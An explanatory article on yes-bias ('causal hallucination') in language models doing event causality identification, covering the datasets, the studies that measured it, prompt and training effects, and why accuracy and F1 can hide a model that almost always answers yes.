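# Asserting relations that are not there: how yes-bias in language models distorts scores, and how it is measured

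## What does it mean to assert a relation that is not there?

In natural language processing, relation classification is the task of deciding whether a particular relation holds between two things mentioned in a text, such as whether a person works for a company or whether one event caused another. Researchers used to train a separate system for each such task on examples that people had labelled by hand. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can attempt the task without that extra training. Researchers ask it whether the relation holds.

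A language model may answer yes far too often when asked whether two things are related. If it answers yes whether or not the relation exists, it will find nearly all the real relations but also assert many that don't exist. Researchers have studied this failure most closely in questions about cause and effect, where they call it causal hallucination.

### Judging causes in a text

Event causality identification is the task of deciding whether a text presents two marked events as cause and effect. Each event is usually marked on a single word, such as the verb "killed" or the noun "earthquake". *The Event StoryLine Corpus* (Caselli and Vossen, 2017) explains its rules for labelling news reports with the sentence "The earthquake killed 14 and left hundred trapped in collapsed buildings."

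The four event words "earthquake", "killed", "trapped" and "collapsed" form six pairs. Caselli and Vossen link four of them as causal pairs: the earthquake explains the killing, the trapping and the collapse, and the collapse also explains the trapping. They don't link "killed" and "trapped", so that pair is non-causal. The earthquake caused both, but the deaths did not trap anyone.

As the example shows, the events in a non-causal pair can be closely related. They come from the same story, often from the same sentence, and here they share a cause. The other unlinked pair, "killed" and "collapsed", is even harder to judge, because anyone who knows about earthquakes will suspect that falling buildings killed some of the fourteen, although the sentence doesn't say so.

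Whether a relation is there depends on the text, not on what is likely in general. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), separates general causal claims (smoking raises the risk of lung cancer) from claims about a concrete situation (smoking caused this patient's cancer). It places event causality identification among the tasks about concrete situations and limits it to causal relations that the text expresses or implies. According to the survey, the task is used in practice to build causal graphs, which show which events led to others. A system that answers yes too often would add many false causal links to such a graph.

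For a language model, each pair becomes a yes-or-no question. Zhao and Yan (2026), in *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, ask whether the two marked words have a causal relationship and instruct the model to explain itself before answering yes or no.

### Two senses of "hallucination"

In most writing on language models, "hallucination" means invented content in free text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the word for "plausible falsehoods". In one of its examples, three popular models answered a question about the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year.

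The meaning of "hallucination" has changed considerably. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on summaries then applied it to statements that the source document does not support, and later writers extended it to factual errors of any kind. The paper proposes a definition that covers all these uses. It counts an output as hallucinated if at least one of its claims is false according to a stated reference, which may be a document, a database or the facts of the real world. For example, if a company missed analysts' expectations according to an article but exceeded them according to the summary, the summary is hallucinated with respect to the article.

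A wrong yes to a closed question technically fits that definition, with the dataset's labels as the reference, but the model contributes much less to the error. To answer the dissertation question wrongly, a model has to make up a title, whereas a wrong yes about "killed" and "trapped" only affirms a relation that the question proposes between two events already in the text. Because there are only two possible answers, a model can also be right about a causal pair without a good reason. Wrong yes answers are easier to count than invented facts, since every answer is either right or wrong by the labels, but it is harder to tell from a single answer how the model reached it.

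"Causal hallucination" is also a narrower term than Liu and colleagues' definition suggests. A wrong no is also a false claim, but *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2023), which reported causal hallucination in OpenAI's GPT models, used the term only for an excess of yes answers. Zhao and Yan likewise define it as a model's tendency to assume causal relationships "regardless of whether such relationships actually exist". Because a tendency shows only over many answers, a single wrong yes is not, strictly speaking, a causal hallucination. The opposite tendency, to deny causal relations that the text supports, is called causal neglect.

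### Counting answers against the truth

To see whether a model tends to assert relations that are not there, researchers ask it about many pairs and group its answers by whether the relation holds. Suppose a test set has 100 pairs, 20 of them causal, and a model produces the following invented results.

| | Causal pairs | Non-causal pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers yes | 18 | 56 | 74 |
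| Model answers no | 2 | 24 | 26 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The 18 correct yeses are true positives, and the 56 wrong ones are false positives. The 24 correct noes are true negatives, and the 2 wrong ones, causal pairs that the model missed, are false negatives. All the usual measures are calculated from these four counts.

| Measure | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all pairs that are causal | 20 / 100 = 20% |
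| True positive rate, or recall | share of causal pairs that get a yes | 18 / 20 = 90% |
| True negative rate | share of non-causal pairs that get a no | 24 / 80 = 30% |
| False positive rate | share of non-causal pairs that get a yes | 56 / 80 = 70% |
| Precision | share of yeses that are correct | 18 / 74 = 24% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 36 / 94 = 38% |

The true negative rate and the false positive rate add up to 100% if every answer is a clear yes or no, but they can add up to less if a model sometimes declines to answer.

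F1 is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). It lies closer to the smaller of the two, so a model cannot get a high F1 by doing well on only one of them. In terms of the table, F1 is twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives and all the errors, which here is 36 / (36 + 56 + 2). Precision, recall and F1 all leave out the 24 true negatives, yet they are the traditional measures for the task. *ERGO* (2022), which presents a system for finding causal links across whole documents, reports all three to keep its results comparable with earlier work.

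The measures also differ in whether they depend on the proportion of causal pairs in the test set. The true positive rate uses only the causal column, and the two rates for non-causal pairs use only the other column, so adding non-causal pairs of the same difficulty does not change these rates. Precision uses both columns, so it falls as causal pairs become rarer, even if the model's behaviour on each kind of pair stays the same.

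### Three collections of labelled text

Causal pairs are rarer in some datasets than in others. *A Survey of Event Causality Identification* (2024) describes ten datasets widely used for the task. Three of them recur in work on causal hallucination, and their makers defined causal links rather differently.

EventStoryLine (Caselli and Vossen, 2017) is a collection of 258 news documents on 22 topics, nearly all of them natural disasters, shootings, accidents, trials or similar events. Two experts linked pairs of events in which one explains why the other happened. They included causing, enabling and preventing, but also counted cases where one event is part of another or entails it. The experts marked 2,265 links by hand, and extending these to other mentions of the same events brought the total to 5,519, of which only 117 are stated in the text as explicit causal relations. On a sample of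 four topics, the overlap between the two experts' links averaged 0.64 on a scale where 1 is full agreement, ranging from 0.48 for a prison escape to 0.72 for a shooting.

Causal-TimeBank is older and much stricter. Mirza and Tonelli (2014), in *An Analysis of Causality between Events and its Relation to Temporal Information*, added causal labels to 183 documents of TimeBank, an existing corpus of English news. They labelled a pair of events only if the wording makes the causation explicit, through a verb such as "caused" or "prevented" or a connective such as "because of". They left out causes that a reader has to infer, reasoning that these are often ambiguous and would lower agreement between annotators. They labelled 318 causal links among 6,811 events, and about 40% of the documents contain none.

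*MAVEN-ERE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is far larger and draws on Wikipedia instead of news. Three annotators labeled each of its 4,480 English articles, and a majority vote settled disagreements. They labeled an event a *cause* of another if the second was inevitable given the first, and a *precondition* if the second would not have happened without the first. Of the 57,992 causal relations, 47,375 are preconditions, so most of them mean only that one event was necessary for another. Agreement between annotators was 0.695 by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

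These rules can give the same pair of events different labels. "Earthquake" and "killed" in the example sentence are a causal pair in EventStoryLine, and they would pass MAVEN-ERE's test for a precondition. Under Mirza and Tonelli's rules they would probably get no label, because no causal verb or connective joins them. A model that answers yes would be right by two standards and wrong by the third. Researchers count some yes answers as wrong even though the relation is arguably there and only the label is missing.

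Causal pairs are a minority in all three datasets, partly because a text seldom connects more than a few of its possible pairs of events. Ten events, for example, make 45 pairs. The share of causal pairs also depends on who prepared the data.

| Dataset and pairs | Version | Causal pairs | All pairs | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EventStoryLine, same sentence | *ERGO* | 1,770 | 7,805 | 22.7% |
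| EventStoryLine, same sentence | Zhao and Yan, five test sets added up | 3,184 | 17,998 | 17.7% |
| EventStoryLine, different sentences | *ERGO* | 3,885 | 62,774 | 6.2% |
| Causal-TimeBank | *ERGO* | 318 | 7,608 | 4.2% |
| Causal-TimeBank, same sentence | Zhao and Yan | 298 | 7,656 | 3.9% |
| MAVEN-ERE, same sentence | Zhao and Yan | 3,359 | 19,642 | 17.1% |

Counts differ between papers because each team prepares the data differently. Dataset creators mainly record the links they found, so whoever runs a test must decide which of the remaining pairs to count as non-causal. Mirza and Tonelli paired each event with the later ones in its sentence and with those in the next sentence. Later teams often keep only pairs within one sentence. This excludes few causal links in Causal-TimeBank, where *DAPrompt* (2023) counts 300 of the 318 as lying inside a sentence. For EventStoryLine, *Enhancing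 Event Causality Identification with Rationale and Structure-Aware Causal Question Answering* (2024) reports 46,521 pairs across sentences and *ERGO* reports 62,774, but both report the same number of causal pairs. Sometimes the experimenter sets the prevalence of causal pairs directly. For a test on pairs from different sentences, Zhao and Yan kept 3,000 causal pairs and drew 10,000 non-causal ones at random. A few discrepancies look like errors. *DAPrompt* and *Identifying while Learning for Document Event Causality Identification* (2024) both report 3,855 causal pairs across sentences, although *DAPrompt*'s own total of 5,655 requires 3,885.

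A precision or F1 score from one paper may therefore not be comparable with a score from another, even when both use the same dataset name. If the invented model above kept its 90% true positive rate and 70% false positive rate on Zhao and Yan's version of Causal-TimeBank, it would give about 268 correct yes answers and about 5,150 wrong ones. Its precision would drop from 24% to 5%.

### Misjudgement or habit

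Zhao and Yan print in full two models' responses that wrongly answer yes to the same question. In a news sentence about the actress Lindsay Lohan, her lawyer argues that she should stay where she is until a judge approves her placement, and the question is whether there is a causal relationship between "argued" and "approves". The label is no, because the lawyer is asking for something and the approval is a separate decision that may or may not come. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, restated the sentence, asserted that it implied a causal relationship, and answered yes. Llama3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, defined "argued", described the lawyer as advocating for approval, and concluded that the approval was a result of the arguing.

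These models may have misread the case and mistaken a request for a cause. That would be an error of judgement, and they might have correctly answered no to a clearer sentence. Or they may lean toward yes on any question of this form. Their explanations don't show which is right, even though they come before the answers, because a model with such a leaning could write a supporting paragraph for nearly any pair. Liu and colleagues draw a similar line. They reserve "hallucination" for errors that come from a false picture of the world, and set apart errors in which a model "may know it is uncertain" but has learned to sound confident anyway. By that definition, a yes that comes from a leaning toward yes might not be a hallucination.

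When a model wrongly says that a pair is cause and effect, it may have misjudged that pair, or it might have answered yes to almost anything. We can't tell which from a single wrong answer. We need the model's answers to many other pairs, including pairs where the right answer is no.

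## What first showed that models over-assert causal relations?

In the spring of 2023, Gao and colleagues asked four OpenAI models whether thousands of event pairs were causally related, and scored the causal and non-causal pairs separately. The models recognised most of the causal pairs, but they also wrongly labelled between 28% and 79% of the non-causal pairs as causal, depending on the model and the dataset.

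Other early evaluations were more favorable. *ChatGPT Evaluation on Sentence Level Relations* (2023) concluded that ChatGPT was strong at detecting causal relationships, based partly on multiple-choice questions. Another evaluation reported 97% accuracy, but Gao and colleagues pointed out that it only asked for the direction of causation in 583 pairs that were all causal. Without unrelated pairs, the test couldn't show whether a model asserts relations that aren't there.

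### Scoring the two kinds of pair separately

Gao and colleagues tested text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which they treated as successive versions of ChatGPT, on event pairs from EventStoryLine, Causal-TimeBank and MAVEN-ERE. In one example sentence, a woman suspended from her job at a food plant returns with a gun, kills two women and critically injures a third co-worker. The question was whether "suspended" and "injuring" are causally related, and the labelled answer is yes.

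The main test gave the models no worked examples. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned BERT, a much smaller and older language model, by training it further on labelled pairs for this one task. Each cell below gives percentage accuracy on causal pairs, then on non-causal pairs.

| Model | EventStoryLine | Causal-TimeBank | MAVEN-ERE |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 80.0 / 43.1 | 75.2 / 41.9 | 92.9 / 21.2 |
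| text-davinci-003 | 74.4 / 67.7 | 64.4 / 71.9 | 75.1 / 53.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 80.2 / 54.4 | 82.6 / 55.0 | 85.8 / 28.5 |
| GPT-4 | 94.7 / 41.4 | 97.4 / 39.1 | 92.4 / 33.9 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 59.5 / 83.6 | 46.4 / 87.8 | 75.7 / 86.9 |

On EventStoryLine, GPT-4 got 94.7% of the causal pairs right but only 41.4% of the non-causal ones, for an overall accuracy of 51.4%. BERT was more accurate on non-causal pairs than on causal ones, and it scored 79.7% overall because most pairs are non-causal. Gao and colleagues attributed BERT's tendency to label pairs non-causal to its training examples, which were also mostly non-causal.

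They concluded that ChatGPT was not a good causal reasoner. The separate scores support the narrower claim that, on the two news collections, EventStoryLine and Causal-TimeBank, GPT-4 and BERT differed less in how well they told the pairs apart than in the kind of error they made. Mean class accuracy, the plain average of the two accuracies, was 68% for GPT-4 and 72% for BERT on EventStoryLine, and 68% and 67% on Causal-TimeBank. BERT was much better only on MAVEN-ERE, 81% to 63%.

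GPT-4's figures are also the least certain, because it was tested on only 1,000 items sampled from each dataset. A sample of that size from Causal-TimeBank contains only about 40 causal pairs, so GPT-4's 97.4% there probably means it missed just one.

The models answered "no" more often as more words separated the two events, and most also did so when a sentence contained more events. They were better at recognising causal relations that the text marks with a phrase such as "lead to" than relations that a reader has to infer.

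To see how the errors arose, Gao and colleagues prompted three of the models to reason before answering and read 100 wrong answers from each. The most common fault was an invented condition, a detail that was not in the sentence but would support a causal link. It accounted for 31% of the errors by text-davinci-003, 39% by GPT-3.5-turbo and 45% by GPT-4. In one case, a man who had lost his job walked into his former office with a shotgun, shot three people and fled. The model's explanation was that walking in with a shotgun caused the fleeing because it was an intimidating situation, and people flee from those. That might explain why the office workers would run, but not why the gunman did.

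The models explained real causal relations well. In a sample of these relations, human judges accepted 82% to 85% of the models' explanations, close to the 89.5% acceptance rate for explanations written by people.

### How multiple choice hides the problem

Gao and colleagues also used two collections of multiple-choice questions. COPA has 1,000 questions about everyday life, and e-CARE has 21,324 on a wider range of subjects. In one such question, a man fell unconscious, and the two possible causes are that an assailant struck him in the head or that the assailant took his wallet. Gao and colleagues split each question into two yes-or-no questions, one for each option, so half of the resulting pairs of events were causal.

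GPT-4 answered 98.1% of the COPA questions correctly as multiple choice but only 68.2% as yes-or-no questions. In the yes-or-no format, it accepted 97.9% of the causal pairs but rejected only 38.5% of the non-causal ones. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 69.7% with the same change of format.

A multiple-choice question hides a model's tendency to say yes, because the model only has to judge the blow to the head a better explanation than the theft. In the yes-or-no version, it has to accept the blow and reject the theft. A model that says yes to both can still rank them correctly and get full marks on the multiple-choice question. GPT-4 accepted 97.9% of the right options and 61.5% of the wrong ones, so if its sample is typical, it said yes to both options in at least 59% of the questions.

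Gao and colleagues give a slightly different explanation, arguing that in a forced choice a model can rely on whichever option is easier to judge and ignore the other. They conclude that earlier studies overestimated ChatGPT by using multiple choice. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues also warn that such questions may reward superficial shortcuts.

The 98.1% does show that GPT-4 could nearly always pick the better of two candidate causes or effects. Much of its trouble with the yes-or-no version of COPA must therefore have come from saying yes too readily, not from an inability to tell the options apart. On e-CARE the two formats gave closer results, 84.5% and 71.2%, and GPT-4 made more mistakes in the ranking itself.

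The older models under-asserted causal relations on e-CARE. Text-davinci-002 accepted only 18.5% of the causal pairs and rejected 95.2% of the non-causal ones, although it had over-asserted on all three event datasets. The direction of a model's bias can evidently depend on the material. Gao and colleagues suggest that e-CARE demands specialist knowledge, which would explain the missed causes. They also suggest that its wrong options are easy to reject because people wrote them to be only weakly related to the event. This second suggestion doesn't fit the newer models' results on COPA. Its wrong options were also written by hand, but GPT-4 rejected fewer non-causal pairs there than in EventStoryLine.

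### Texts rarely deny a cause

Gao and colleagues suspected that models say yes so often mainly because of reporting bias, a mismatch between how often things occur and how often people write about them. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) traces the idea to a 2013 paper by Gordon and Van Durme and notes that such a mismatch can affect any model trained on text. People often write that one event led to another but seldom that two events were unrelated, so a model's training text contains few examples of causation being absent.

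Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they couldn't have searched OpenAI's training data. The closest test is in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* by Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), who used two open models, OLMo and BLOOM, whose training texts are public. They searched these texts for correct and incorrect causal statements and found exact matches for the correct ones about 12 times as often. "Smoking causes lung cancer" appeared 13,652 times in OLMo's training text, and "lung cancer causes smoking" appeared 99 times.

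They then invented 100 causal relations between things with made-up names, such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted each relation 1,000 times into ordinary documents, and trained OLMo further on those documents. In some versions they also inserted denials ("X does not cause Y") 10, 100 or 1,000 times. When asked whether the relation held, the model answered yes less often as the number of denials increased.

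So denials in the training text do make a model less likely to answer yes, as the reporting-bias explanation requires. However, the experiment tested relations that the text had already stated 1,000 times, whereas reporting bias is supposed to explain why a model answers yes about two events that no text has linked.

Another test by Feng and colleagues shows that general knowledge can override what a text says. They took 100 well-supported causal relations from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims from the web, and gave models short scenarios that made each relation less likely, as light rain and good drains make flooding less likely. GPT-4o still said yes in 60.2% of these cases, and GPT-3.5-turbo in 67.4%. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, did so in only 14.4%.

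Reporting bias can't be the whole explanation, because models that learned from similar text aren't all biased toward yes. Text-davinci-002, for example, gave many wrong "no" answers on e-CARE, which reporting bias doesn't easily explain. The 2026 survey still lists reporting bias only as "one possible explanation".

### Taking order or association for causation

The order of events in a text may also mislead a model. Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, further trained Meta's Llama 2 on thousands of short descriptions of fictional events with names like "event40" and "event28". The descriptions gave the order in which the events happened but never mentioned causes. For a pair of events, the researchers then checked whether the model gave the highest probability to the statement that the earlier one caused the later one, that the later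 one caused the earlier one, or that neither caused the other.

At first the model learned little more than word order. When the training sentences always named the earlier event first ("X preceded Y"), the model chose the causal relation in 92.6% of cases if it was worded "X causes Y", but in only 1.9% if it was worded "Y is caused by X". When the training sentences always named the later event first ("Y followed X"), it chose "X causes Y" in 0% of cases and "Y is caused by X" in 100%.

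Ordinary text may encourage this habit. Joshi and colleagues examined 40 familiar causal relations in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. When a cause and its effect appeared close together, the cause came first about 61% of the time.

Varying the word order in as little as 10% of the training sentences weakened the habit, but it exposed a tendency to infer that the earlier event had caused the later one, an error known as the post hoc fallacy. When the only options were "X causes Y" and "X does not cause Y", the smallest Llama 2 chose causation 71% of the time. Larger models made the error more often in the three-way version.

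When Joshi and colleagues instead trained the model on statements about where events took place, it correctly chose "no causal relation" for 84.5% of the unrelated pairs, so it was not generally inclined to assert causes. Adding explicit statements about causes to the training text, including denials such as "event6 does not cause event8", also reduced the post hoc error. The model then chose "no causal relation" more often even for pairs that those sentences didn't mention. Because the denials affected these pairs too, this result supports the reporting-bias explanation better than Feng and colleagues' experiment does.

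Both experiments involved further training, whereas Gao and colleagues gave the models a sentence and asked about it directly. There is some evidence on how newer models judge time when they read a story directly, but none on how they judge causes. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) examined pairs of events that a story narrates in reverse order. About three quarters of the errors by DeepSeek, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini matched the order of narration. But reversal had no significant effect once the analysis controlled for the correct relation and the distance between sentences.

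Events can also look causally linked because they belong to the same story. In *Mitigating Causal Bias in LLMs via Potential Outcomes Framework and Actual Causality Theory*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) read GPT-3.5-turbo's full responses and concluded that it treated events that appear together as cause and effect. Their only evidence is the model's own explanations.

Two experiments on other tasks gave similar results. *CLEAR-3K* (2025) tests whether a model can tell if one statement explains another. Models generally rejected an explanation when one of the statements was false, but when both were true, they struggled to tell a real explanation from a statement on a related subject. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used a task that psychologists use to test whether people infer causes from data that don't support them, and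 found that every model tested did so.

### Did preference training make it worse?

Gao and colleagues also suspected reinforcement learning from human feedback, or preference training, in which people compare a model's responses and developers train it to produce more of the kind those people prefer. Newer OpenAI models answered yes more often. On the yes-or-no version of COPA, accuracy on non-causal pairs fell from 82.3% for text-davinci-003 to 43.2% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 38.5% for GPT-4.

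Gao and colleagues' results don't clearly show that preference training caused this. By their account, OpenAI used it to turn text-davinci-002 into text-davinci-003, and that step made the model less likely to say yes on all three event datasets. On EventStoryLine, accuracy on non-causal cases rose from 43.1% to 67.7%, while accuracy on causal cases fell by less than 6 points. On COPA and e-CARE, the same step made the model more likely to say yes, but it had been missing many real causes there. Wrong yeses rose again with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they say OpenAI made by training text-davinci-003 further on conversations. OpenAI did not disclose how it made GPT-4.

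Gao and colleagues could not inspect OpenAI's methods, so they ran a small experiment on FLAN-T5-Large, an open model from Google. They gave it preference training on a public dataset from Anthropic. On EventStoryLine, its accuracy on causal pairs rose from 91.1% to 97.9%, and its accuracy on non-causal pairs fell from 18.6% to 1.5%. The pattern was the same on the other two datasets, where non-causal accuracy was below 1% after training.

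The researchers offer two possible reasons why preference training made the model say yes. The word "yes" appears about twice as often as "no" in the preferred responses, and only about 10% of the "why" questions contain the word "not". Either might teach a model to say yes, but they didn't test this by removing the imbalance and retraining. The model was also inaccurate before this training, with a mean class accuracy of about 55% on EventStoryLine. Afterwards it said yes to nearly everything and scored 50%, which is what a model would get without reading the sentences. The experiment shows that preference training can have this effect on one small model, but not that it had the same effect on GPT-4.

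Later comparisons suggest that training after the initial stage can push a model toward yes or toward no. In tests by Zhao, Li and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B leaned toward no. On documents of up to 300 words, its accuracy was 49.3 points higher on non-causal pairs than on causal ones. A version trained further on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which also leaned toward yes, was 35.6 points more accurate on causal pairs. Both Qwen versions had learned from the same original text, so reporting bias can't explain why they leaned in opposite directions. The 2026 survey suggests that instruction tuning, a further stage of training on example requests and responses, may have made Qwen models more cautious.

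Studies of other yes-or-no questions don't find a uniform leaning toward yes either. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models for the human tendency to agree with survey statements and found that putting questions in yes-or-no form significantly changed their answers. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that this change was toward no in English. Its own results show some models leaning strongly toward yes and others strongly toward no.

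### What changing the prompt did

Gao and colleagues also changed the prompt. The table shows results in percent for text-davinci-003 on EventStoryLine, with mean class accuracy in the last column.

| Prompt | Causal pairs | Non-causal pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 74.4 | 67.7 | 71 |
| Asking for a "one-step" relation | 44.4 | 91.7 | 68 |
| Asking with "lead to" | 88.3 | 46.5 | 67 |
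| Asking with "give rise to" | 90.8 | 53.7 | 72 |
| Counterfactual question | 98.5 | 0.8 | 50 |
| 2 causal and 4 non-causal examples | 98.4 | 18.2 | 58 |
| 4 causal and 48 non-causal examples | 71.7 | 77.0 | 74 |
| Step by step, no examples | 32.8 | 42.4 | 38 |
| Step by step, 4 causal and 2 non-causal examples | 97.1 | 41.1 | 69 |
| Step by step, 4 causal and 8 non-causal examples | 76.8 | 62.4 | 70 |

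Most changes in wording reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Asking for a "one-step" causal relationship raised accuracy on non-causal pairs by 24 points but lowered it on causal pairs by 30. Overall accuracy still rose from 68.9% to 84.4%, higher than BERT's, because non-causal pairs are much more common than causal ones. However, the model now missed more than half of the causal pairs.

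The loss may have come partly from the labels. EventStoryLine labels many pairs as causal when the link runs through other events, as in the case of the suspended worker. *SERE* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to sort a subset of the dataset's causal pairs, and it classed roughly equal numbers as direct and indirect. A model that takes "one-step" literally would reject the indirect ones.

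Phrases that mean nearly the same thing to people also had different effects. Asking with "lead to" made the model more likely to say yes and a little worse on average, while "give rise to" produced more correct yeses with a smaller loss on non-causal pairs. Gao and colleagues think the model had learned a somewhat different concept of causation from each phrase. The counterfactual prompt, based on the idea that an effect would not have happened without its cause, produced a yes for almost every pair, which they attribute to poor counterfactual reasoning.

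In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo had to list every causal pair in a sentence instead of judging two named events. It found at most 16% of the real pairs, compared with 80% when asked the original question, and most of the pairs it listed were wrong. This test doesn't isolate yes-bias, because the model also has to work out which words count as events.

Worked examples, at least in small numbers, did more harm than the changes in wording. With two causal and four non-causal examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 answered yes for more than four fifths of the non-causal pairs. Most of the examples had the answer no, so the model wasn't simply copying the more common answer. Putting the non-causal examples first helped slightly. Gao and colleagues suggest that examples bring out what the model already does best, which is recognising causal pairs. But they drew the examples at random and used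 the same ones for every question in a given setting, so some of the differences may be due to the particular examples.

Adding 48 non-causal examples raised accuracy on non-causal pairs by 9 points and lowered it on causal pairs by less than 3. This was a modest gain on average, though Gao and colleagues dismissed it as improving one kind of accuracy at the expense of the other. On e-CARE, where text-davinci-003 had tended to answer no, two causal and two non-causal examples raised causal accuracy from 41.0% to 74.6% and lowered non-causal accuracy from 86.4% to 64.1%, which also improved the average.

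Hao and colleagues found that well-chosen examples can reduce over-assertion. For each question, they gave GPT-4o-mini one causal and one non-causal example with a similar structure. On EventStoryLine, precision rose from 28.4% to 48.3%, but recall fell from 82.9% to 51.5%. They don't report accuracy on non-causal pairs. If about 18% of the pairs were causal, as in Gao and colleagues' version of the dataset, that accuracy must have risen from about 55% to 88%, and the average of accuracy on causal and non-causal pairs by only about one point. The same calculation for Gemini 1.5 Pro gives a gain of about six points, so that model also got better at telling the two kinds of pair apart.

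Asking a model to reason step by step has had the least consistent results. With no examples, it lowered text-davinci-003's accuracy on both causal and non-causal pairs. The average accuracy across the two was 38%, well below the 50% that random answers would give, which suggests many responses contained no clear yes or no. With worked examples of reasoning, the model usually leaned further toward yes. Gao and colleagues noticed that its reasoning was worse for non-causal pairs and concluded that step-by-step prompts could aggravate causal hallucination.

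Zhao and Yan found a slight change in the other direction in small models. Step-by-step prompting narrowed the gap between Qwen2.5-1.5B's two class accuracies from 84 to 70 points, but their mean also fell, from 53% to 51%. Zhao, Li and colleagues found a much larger shift toward no when they tested GPT-3.5-turbo on whole documents, with equal numbers of causal and non-causal pairs. On documents of up to 300 words, the model went from 4.2 points better on causal pairs to 46.5 points better on non-causal ones, while its overall accuracy fell only from 70.6% to 67.2%.

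## How can overall accuracy hide a model that nearly always says yes?

Overall accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, whether the right answer is yes or no. It can stay almost the same when a model shifts from favoring yes to favoring no, because the additional correct noes nearly make up for the lost correct yeses. This happened with GPT-3.5-turbo under step-by-step prompting.

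The effect is easy to see once accuracy is split into its parts. Let π be the prevalence, TPR the true positive rate and TNR the true negative rate. In a test of *n* pairs, π*n* are causal, and the model gets a share TPR of those right. The other (1 − π)*n* pairs are non-causal, and it gets a share TNR of those right. Adding the two and dividing by *n* gives

accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × TNR.

Accuracy is therefore an average of the two rates, weighted by prevalence (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026, *Performance metrics in machine learning*). Only the rates depend on the model, since whoever put the test together set the prevalence.

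Overall accuracy depends on the mix of causal and non-causal pairs, even when a model's accuracy on each kind stays the same. In an invented example, model A leans toward yes, accepting 80% of causal pairs and rejecting 60% of non-causal ones. Model B leans toward no, accepting 60% of causal pairs and rejecting 80% of non-causal ones. If half the pairs are causal, both score 70%. In Zhao and Yan's version of EventStoryLine, where 17.7% of the pairs are causal, A would score 0.177 × 80 + 0.823 × 60, or about 63.5%, and B would score about 76.5%. If 90% of the pairs were causal, A would score 78% and B 62%.

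A's accuracy rises with prevalence because A does better on causal pairs than on non-causal ones. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, a 2024 guide, gives the general rule that accuracy rises with prevalence if the true positive rate is higher than the true negative rate, and falls if it is lower. A model biased toward yes will therefore score higher on a test that contains more real relations.

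A reader can also use the formula to work out the share of causal pairs when a paper doesn't state it. Gao and colleagues reported 80.2% accuracy on causal pairs, 54.4% on non-causal pairs and 59.0% overall for GPT-3.5-turbo on EventStoryLine, which means about 18% of the pairs were causal.

### Models that give the same answer every time

A model that always says yes has a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of 0%, so its accuracy equals the prevalence. A model that always says no has an accuracy of one minus the prevalence. On the EventStoryLine pairs, always-yes scores 17.7%, while always-no scores 82.3% and beats both judges. On a balanced set, always-yes and always-no both score 50%. At 90% prevalence, always-yes scores 90% and beats both judges.

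Real models come close to always saying yes. Zhao and Yan combined Qwen2.5-1.5B with Dr.ECI, a prompting method based on principles of causal inference, and the model answered yes for every pair. Without that method, the same model accepted about 95% of causal pairs and rejected about 11% of non-causal ones. By the formula, its overall accuracy would be 26% on their EventStoryLine pairs and 53% on a balanced set. On a set with 90% causal pairs, it would be 86%, which would hide how poorly the model does on non-causal pairs.

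Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC)*, give a medical example of this problem. A test set contains 91 sick patients and 9 healthy people, and a classifier labels 90 of the patients and all 9 healthy people as sick. Its accuracy is 90%, although it identified none of the healthy people correctly.

In the event datasets, causal pairs are a minority, so a yes-bias lowers accuracy, but the low score alone doesn't show the cause. GPT-4's accuracy on EventStoryLine was 51.4%, close to that of random guessing, yet it accepted nearly all of the causal pairs, where random guessing would have accepted about half.

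### Why F1 favours yes

Researchers often report F1 because accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. F1 comes from information retrieval, where a search system correctly rejects nearly every document in a collection. Counting those rejections would make almost any system look excellent, so F1 leaves them out. But in event causality identification, recognising that two events are not causally related is half of the task.

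Baygin and colleagues show that F1 can hide how poorly a classifier rejects negative cases. They fix the true positives at 90, the missed positives at 10 and the false positives at 10, and vary only the true negatives. F1 is 90% whether the classifier correctly rejects none of 10 negative cases or 10,000 of 10,010. False positives lower F1, but the score doesn't depend on the total number of negative cases.

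For a model that always says yes, F1 depends only on prevalence. All π*n* causal pairs become true positives, all (1 − π)*n* non-causal pairs become false positives, and there are no false negatives. So

F1 = 2π*n* / (2π*n* + (1 − π)*n*) = 2π / (1 + π).

Always answering yes gives an F1 of 30.1% on the EventStoryLine pairs, 66.7% on a balanced set and 94.7% when 90% of the pairs have the relation. On the balanced set, judge B has the same F1 as always answering yes, although B gets 70% of the pairs right and always answering yes gets only 50%.

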